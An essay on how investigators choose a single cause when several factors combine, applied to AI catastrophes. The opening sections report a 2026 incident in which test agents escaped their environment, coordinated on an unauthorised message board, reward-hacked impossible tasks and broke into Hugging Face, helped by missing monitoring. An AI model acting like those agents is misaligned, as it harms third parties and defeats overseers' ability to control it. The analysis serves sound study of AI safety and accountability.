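In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. AI agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

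The incident differs from the worked case because the model mainly responsible was built only for research, and OpenAI was not releasing it. The tests were also a kind of safety work. But OpenAI's account includes both misaligned models and missing precautions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of misalignment. The agents tried to get high scores without doing their tasks as intended (reward hacking), persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

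OpenAI also blamed itself for not giving these internal tests all the safeguards it used for customers, and for responding too slowly to early warnings. Axios put the early warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If the team had then stopped the tests, the attack would not have happened, so the missing monitoring looks like a necessary factor alongside the agents' behaviour.

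OpenAI's longer technical report gives two answers to whether the misalignment was normal. It attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but also describes reward hacking as a common problem in all current frontier language models. These claims are compatible because common factors can combine in a rare way. An advocate could quote the first to present the incident as a freak event, or the second to argue that OpenAI should have expected trouble.

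The reduced safeguards were usual too, at least inside OpenAI. The company turned some of them off so that the tests would measure its models' full capabilities. This was a sensible reason for removing safeguards that would have blocked the test tasks, but it doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since monitoring could have run without interfering with the agents. By Hand's reasoning, the routine use of such tests would not show that OpenAI had taken reasonable care. The company now requires monitoring for all tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

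METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, issued a joint report that answers seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Wijk and colleagues found that the test itself had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

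Wijk and colleagues describe the motive slightly differently from OpenAI. They thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI's summary emphasises agents' attempts to look up solutions.

OpenAI did not list competition among the causes, and none of the seven questions in the joint report is about it. These omissions are weak evidence that competition played no part, because OpenAI was investigating itself and the outside researchers had agreed with the company on what they would examine. They spent six days on its premises, studying mainly the agents' messages and reasoning. Those records could show why an agent joined the attack, but not why managers had left the tests without monitoring. The House committee learned about the pressure on Boeing because it investigated how the company was run.

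There is also no published evidence that a rival's progress led OpenAI to leave out the monitoring or miss the warnings. Staff may instead have underestimated what the agents could do. METR has called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. To find out whether a lab had been racing, investigators would also need to see its release schedule, its original test plans and what its managers wrote about their rivals.

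## Which norms should govern the choice

Someone investigating Lab A's catastrophe could know how often labs race, which rules Lab A broke and how courts treat common practices, and still not know whether to name racing or misalignment as the cause. They would also have to decide which norms should count. One way to decide is to ask what people gain by picking out abnormal factors as causes.

*Cause and Norm* argues that the habit usually leads people to a good place to intervene, even if they aren't looking for one when they name a cause. For each kind of norm, it gives a separate reason for changing what is abnormal.

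### Three reasons to change what is abnormal

Statistical norms matter because a remedy should also work in future cases. The authors whose reviewer disliked the word "and" could have avoided rejection by hardly using it or by getting a more typical reviewer. Only the second change would help them next time, because few reviewers care about "and". The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. If the hospital in the drug story wanted more patients to get the drug, it would achieve little by encouraging pharmacists, who sign such requests anyway, and would have to encourage the doctors, who usually refuse.

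If most labs race and few models are misaligned, running the full tests looks like writing the paper without "and", an unusual effort to guard against something that rarely turns up. Suppose that labs rush 90 of every 100 releases, and that one model in 100 has a dangerous goal, whether or not its lab rushed. Then, on average:

Finishing the tests for one rushed release prevents 0.01 catastrophes

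Giving one misaligned model the intended goals prevents 0.9 catastrophes

Correcting a misaligned model therefore does 90 times as much good as finishing the tests for a rushed one. But an editor can recognise a reviewer with odd views and stop using him, whereas developers can't identify the one misaligned model without testing. To be sure of including it, they would have to use a better training method on all 100 models, but they would have to add tests to only 90. The advantage of targeting the rarer factor therefore largely disappears when developers don't know which model has it.

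Moral norms matter to the choice because a remedy should improve something bad, not make something good worse to compensate. The philosophy department could prevent a shortage of pens by stopping the professor from taking them or by making the assistant go without. Even if both methods worked equally well, stopping the professor would be better. In the worked case, this counts against restricting the labs' customers while letting the labs race.

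It also slightly favours changing the racing rather than the misalignment, provided that racing was wrong. A model's goal is not morally bad in itself, any more than a misplaced wire is. But the preference is weak, because correcting the goal wouldn't spoil anything good either. If the rival was so reckless that Lab A was right to hurry, the preference reverses, because making Lab A wait would have given up something good.

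Norms of proper functioning matter because other people rely on a system working as designed. Lauren should have oiled the factory's machines. If Jane did it instead, she might neglect her own job, and the two of them would have to keep checking who had done what. If all the workers follow the design, none of them needs to understand the whole factory. Hitchcock and Knobe point out that this matters even when the rules aren't morally important. In their example, employees of a corrupt company that makes expensive dolls might do nothing morally wrong by ignoring its production rules, but production would suffer.

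In the worked case, both the model and Lab A's release process departed from their designs. The model should have pursued the goals its developers intended, and the release process should have included twelve weeks of tests. The model's goal looks more like the misplaced wire, but the tests are easier to restore. An electrician can put the wire back by following the wiring diagram, and Lab A could run the tests by following its own plan, but nobody has a similar plan for giving a model exactly the intended goals.

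If misalignment is rare and we can find it, the wish for a remedy that works in future cases is therefore a reason to choose misalignment as the cause, while the other two reasons tend to support choosing racing. Hitchcock and Knobe don't say which reason should take priority when the reasons conflict, and they accept that people's usual criteria will sometimes miss the best remedy. They also distinguish their view from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's proposal that the cause of a harm is whoever could have avoided it at the least cost. By Calabresi's test, we would need to compare the cost of nine more weeks of testing with the cost of every other way of preventing the catastrophe.

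### The case for what usually happens

Statistical norms are attractive mainly because people can apply them without agreeing about morality. Someone who thinks racing is reckless and someone who thinks it is a duty can both count the releases with unfinished tests. If they agree on a reference class, they should get the same number.

Statistical norms also suit anyone who asks, as in Lipton's contrast, why this rushed release ended in catastrophe when others did not.

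At present the advantage of being measurable is mostly theoretical, because nobody has published the counts. A more serious objection is that, under a purely statistical standard, an industry can remove its own conduct from the list of causes by making that conduct common. Suppose that ten labs each release one model a year, that 30% of models are misaligned, and that only Lab A and one other lab race. Racing is rarer than misalignment, so racing is the cause of Lab A's catastrophe. If two more labs had been racing that year, racing would have been more common than misalignment, and misalignment would have been the cause, even though Lab A's conduct and its results would have been exactly the same.

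A defender of statistical norms could reply that someone can still be to blame for a mere condition. Courts do not accept an industry's custom as a complete defence, so a court could hold Lab A liable even if everyone agreed to call the model's goal the cause. This is a fair reply about courts, but the choice of cause also affects what people repair.

Suppose three catastrophes occur in successive years. In the first, a model pursues an unintended goal. In the second, criminals exploit a security flaw to steal a model. In the third, a faulty filter lets a user obtain instructions for a weapon. All three labs were racing and did not finish their tests, which would have found each fault in time. If each fault is rare and racing is usual, separate inquiries will name three different causes and recommend three different repairs. None will recommend finishing the tests, so the next rare fault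 will also get through.

The comparison between racing and oxygen fails here. We don't usually call oxygen the cause of a fire, partly because it is always there and partly because we would not want to get rid of it. In Hart and Honoré's laboratory, where the staff could keep oxygen out and had good reason to, its presence could be the cause of a fire. AI labs could likewise stop racing, even if they would give up a lot by doing so.

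Calling racing "normal" may also lead readers to think it is acceptable. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of schools that, less than a hundred years ago, often forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands. Because most people wrote with the right hand, teachers mistakenly concluded that something was wrong with using the left. Vaughan found a similar shift from "usual" to "acceptable" at NASA over several years of launches.

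### Young on accepted conditions

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, criticised the habit of treating ordinary business conditions as nobody's fault. Her main example is the clothing industry. She wrote that violations of the most basic health and safety standards were normal in sweatshops. Many factories had blocked exits and little fire equipment.

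Responsibility for these conditions is hard to assign because so many firms are involved. Young describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the retailer's specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories, and these also sent work to people's homes. The firms at each stage usually believed they were working on thin margins against strong competition.

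Young calls the result a structural injustice, which arises when many people and organisations pursue their own aims within "accepted norms". Participants are responsible because they belong to the process that causes the harm, even if they didn't direct it or intend its results. She contrasts this with a liability model, under which we look for particular wrongdoers and take the background conditions as given.

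Economists sometimes argue that under normal market conditions, raising some workers' wages will cost other workers their jobs. Young replies that if normal wages are too low to live on, their argument is mainly "an argument against accepting normal market conditions". This is her most useful remark for the worked case, where Lab A might similarly be right that competition leaves no time for twelve weeks of tests. That would be a reason to change how labs compete rather than to treat short tests as a harmless part of the background.

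Young was asking who has a duty to put an injustice right, so her argument doesn't show that racing rather than misalignment was the cause. Her answer would probably include Lab A's rival and investors as well as Lab A. Lab A also differs from a shopper who doesn't know where a shirt came from, because its managers made a particular decision and an investigator could identify them. Young gives us a reason to criticise common conditions, but we need another reason to rank them above a rare malfunction.

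### The case for what ought to happen

Prescriptive norms seem to provide that reason, because a lab that violates one is still in breach even if many other labs violate it too. They also direct attention to what should change. If Lab A should have finished its tests, then calling racing the cause shows other labs what to do differently.

But companies can escape some prescriptive norms too. A lab can rewrite its safety framework before a release to permit what would have been a breach, and an industry can do the same for all its members by persuading legislators to repeal a testing law. If we judged only by the written rules, racing would no longer count as the cause, although it would be just as dangerous. A moral norm against racing is harder to escape, since no company can repeal it, but people disagree more about moral norms than about what a statute says.

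Suppose two investigators agree that the catastrophe needed both racing and misalignment, and that the full tests would have found the goal. One thinks the rival was reckless and Lab A was right to hurry, while the other thinks nothing could justify cutting the tests. If they judge by moral norms, they are likely to name different causes. Someone who reads only that "racing caused the catastrophe" can't tell how much of this is a finding about the tests and how much is a judgement about the lab.

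Halpern and Hitchcock consider five versions of the worry that, if norms help to decide what counts as a cause, causation may become subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, dependent on context and vague. They accept that the selection of particular causes has these features, and call it "the wrong place to look for objectivity". In their view, the causal structure is objective once we have chosen a suitable set of factors to include in the equations.

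Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the difference with a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. Her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. Everybody agrees that the flowers would have lived if the weather had been cooler or the neighbour had watered them, but philosophers have taken at least four positions on whether the neighbour's failure was a cause. Some say that omissions are never causes, others that they are genuine causes in cases like this, and others that they have a secondary status. A fourth group says it depends on whether watering the flowers was the neighbour's job. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent all four views with the same equations by changing only the ranking of what is normal.

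The two investigators of Lab A are in a similar position. They don't need to agree on whether the lab was right to hurry before studying whether the full tests would have found the goal. Each would also have to give reasons for their choice of norms, so I think the choice can depend on values without being arbitrary. The two may still disagree after giving their reasons.

### Norms and the underlying causal facts

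In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald separates causes from norms more sharply. She accepts that norms influence which factor people call the cause, but denies that this is good reason to think norms help determine what causes what. We ordinarily think causation would exist in much the same way if humans had never evolved, which it could not if it depended on their customs and moral rules.

Her alternative is causal relativism, the view that one thing causes another only relative to a set of possibilities. In the pen story, if we compare what happened with a possibility in which the assistant takes a pen and the professor doesn't, the professor's action caused the shortage. If we compare it instead with one in which the professor takes a pen and the assistant doesn't, the assistant's action caused it. Both causal relations are real, and norms merely lead us to pay attention to one of them.

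McDonald supports this view with evidence about how people learn to recognise causes. In a classic experiment, one shape moves across a screen and stops when it touches another, which then starts to move. People see the first shape as launching the second, unless the gap or delay between them is too large. They don't need to know what such shapes usually do or ought to do. Infants rely on cues like these in their earliest causal learning, so McDonald suggests that our first concept of a cause doesn't involve norms, even if the adult concept does.

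On McDonald's account, racing caused the catastrophe relative to the possibility that Lab A finished its tests, and misalignment caused it relative to the possibility that the model had the intended goals. A change in the law affects neither fact. But the investigator still has to choose which fact to put in the summary. McDonald says settling on a single set of norms will always require us to consider our interests and purposes.

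In *Demoralizing causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery tested whether moral views affect causal judgements when people learn from a series of cases. In their story, Jones wants to kill some rare orchids because his neighbour hopes to use them to cure cancer. He injects liquid from a stolen bottle labelled "poison" into a greenhouse hose, but the bottle might contain poison, fertiliser or water. Participants saw 48 plants one at a time, some exposed to the liquid and some not, and then rated its effect on a scale from −100 to +100. They also judged, in a morally neutral story, whether contact with a plant caused a skin disease.

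In two experiments, with 63 and 48 participants, the pattern of cases strongly affected causal ratings, but whether participants read the story about Jones or the neutral one made no significant difference. Participants did blame Jones, rating his blameworthiness at an average of 7.87 out of 9 in the larger experiment. Danks and colleagues then gave other people a purely verbal version, which said only that most, few or about half of the plants had died. These people gave higher causal ratings for the story about Jones than for the neutral one.

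Danks and colleagues conclude that norms influence some but not all kinds of causal thinking. They could have missed a small effect, since they estimated their chance of detecting one at 80% in the larger experiment and 68% in the smaller. Their result also doesn't apply directly to Lab A. Participants judged how strongly a single factor tended to produce an effect over many cases, whereas an investigator of the catastrophe has to choose which of two factors caused a single event. Most people would also learn about the catastrophe from a written or spoken account, and moral views did make a difference in that condition.

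The experiments suggest that people could learn from records of many releases how much racing raises the risk of harm, and that they might largely agree about this even if they disagreed about whether racing was wrong. The two investigators would then agree on more, but they would still have to decide which factor to call the cause.

### Letting the purpose decide

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the philosopher R.G. Collingwood held that in practical matters a cause is something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else. Since people control different things, they name different causes. In his example, a car skids on a bend and overturns. For the driver, the cause is taking the bend too fast; for the county surveyor, who is responsible for the road, it is a fault in the road; and for the manufacturer, it is the car's design.

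In the worked case, Collingwood's approach implies that Lab A's managers should name racing as the cause, because they chose the release date, while the people who trained the model should name its goal. An advantage of this approach is that nobody can pass the problem to somebody else. For example, the driver can't improve the road, so he has to think about his driving.

Ordinary causal judgements also seem to reflect how much control a person had. In three experiments described in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants rated people with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than ignorant people who had done the same thing. This was because participants could think of more ways the knowledgeable person might have prevented the outcome. Lab A knew it was cutting its tests but did not know about the model's goal, so people may find it easier to imagine the lab changing its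 schedule than changing the goal.

After a disaster, people care about understanding and blame as well as control. The philosopher Joel Feinberg separated three standards for choosing a cause, which the psychologist Mark Alicke lists in *Culpable Causation* (1992). The "lantern" standard picks the factor that sheds the most light on what happened, the "handle" standard picks the one we can use to control such events, and the "stain" standard picks the one we blame. Alicke connects the lantern with Hart and Honoré's abnormal condition.

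These standards suggest different answers for different investigators. An engineer who trains models needs to know why this one acquired a goal that similar models did not. This engineer would compare it with models that work properly, and so would name misalignment as the cause. An engineer who runs the tests would name the missing nine weeks as the cause and want to know which of the cancelled tests would have revealed the goal.

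A court in a negligence case judges Lab A's conduct by prescriptive norms, so racing is the factor it should examine. It can still accept that misalignment was also a cause.

A regulator wants to prevent catastrophes at every lab, including those that have not raced yet. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected number of catastrophes in a year is:

Number of releases × share that labs rush × share of models that are misaligned

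Suppose a testing law would halve the share of rushed releases, and a research programme costing the same would reduce the share of misaligned models by a tenth. The law would prevent half of the catastrophes and the programme a tenth of them. These fractions don't depend on whether racing is more common than misalignment, or on whether racing already breaks a rule. The regulator should name racing as the cause because it can reduce racing more than misalignment for the same money. If researchers found a training method that nearly eliminated misalignment, the regulator should name misalignment instead.

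This example also shows a limit to Hitchcock and Knobe's defence of norms. They argue that abnormal factors are usually good targets for intervention. But a regulator with good evidence about what each remedy would achieve doesn't need to rely on what is usually true. Norms are more useful to people who have to decide quickly or know little about the remedies, including most people who read about a disaster.

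The choice is hardest for someone who maintains a database of AI risks, because readers will use it for different purposes. A single label, probably misalignment, would help explain the event but hide the racing from a regulator. A second field for the conditions that let the fault reach the public would solve most of the problem. Grey and Segerie's "risk amplifiers" could supply the entries, as long as the database recorded them for each event and not only in a general introduction.

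The purpose that should decide the choice is the one the audience has a right to expect from the investigator, so letting the purpose decide doesn't allow everyone to choose a convenient answer. Lab A's lawyers aim to protect Lab A, but the public sets up a safety inquiry to prevent further accidents, so the inquiry's members can't reasonably choose a cause to protect a company's share price. An inquiry with several purposes may need to name several causes.

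### Naming both factors

An investigator could instead decline to choose and name both racing and misalignment as causes. Such a report is accurate, and it doesn't require its readers to share the investigator's moral views. Mill and Lewis would approve, and so might the Indonesian investigators who listed nine factors for the Lion Air crash.

However, an investigator who names both racing and misalignment is still selecting among causes. The catastrophe also required electricity and customers, which nobody proposes to include in the summary, so the investigator has already used some norm to leave out such causes.

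Naming both causes also leaves out which one should take priority. A government that can fund only one programme would get no help in choosing between enforcing tests and paying for research. Lab A could quote the part of the finding about the model, while the people who made the model quoted the part about the schedule. Journalists might also reduce the finding to one factor, as DW's headline did with the Lion Air report.

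An investigator can avoid some of these losses by explaining how the two factors fit together. For example, "Lab A cut its tests, and so released a model whose unintended goal those tests would have found" gives each factor a role. The investigator can then state which factor each recommendation addresses and how much harm they expect it to prevent. For a general inquiry, I think this is better than naming either factor alone. It is less suitable for someone who has to make a particular decision, such as the regulator with a limited budget.

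### Saying which norm was used

If statistical norms alone decided what should change or who is at fault, an industry could clear itself by making its conduct common. That seems to me a decisive argument against using them alone for those purposes, but not against using them to explain why one rushed release ended badly when others did not. Prescriptive norms do make causes value-laden, as critics complain, but that is a reason to be open about the values, since some choices of cause are meant to guide conduct and can't be neutral about it. McDonald and Danks and colleagues give good reasons to establish what depended on what before bringing in any norm.

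Anyone who names a single cause should state the purpose of the choice and the kind of norm behind it. For a statistical norm, readers need the reference class and the count. For a prescriptive norm, they need to know which law, promise or moral principle the investigator is applying and whether it applied at the time. Someone who combines frequency and acceptability in one score should give the weight on each, because a modest change in the weights can reverse the verdict. It also helps to say whether another reasonable norm would have given a different answer.

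For Lab A, such a statement might read: "The catastrophe would not have happened without both the shortened tests and the model's unintended goal. We call the shortened tests the cause because Lab A's published framework required twelve weeks of testing, and our task is to recommend rules for future releases. If we had asked only what was unusual among that year's releases, we might have named the goal instead."
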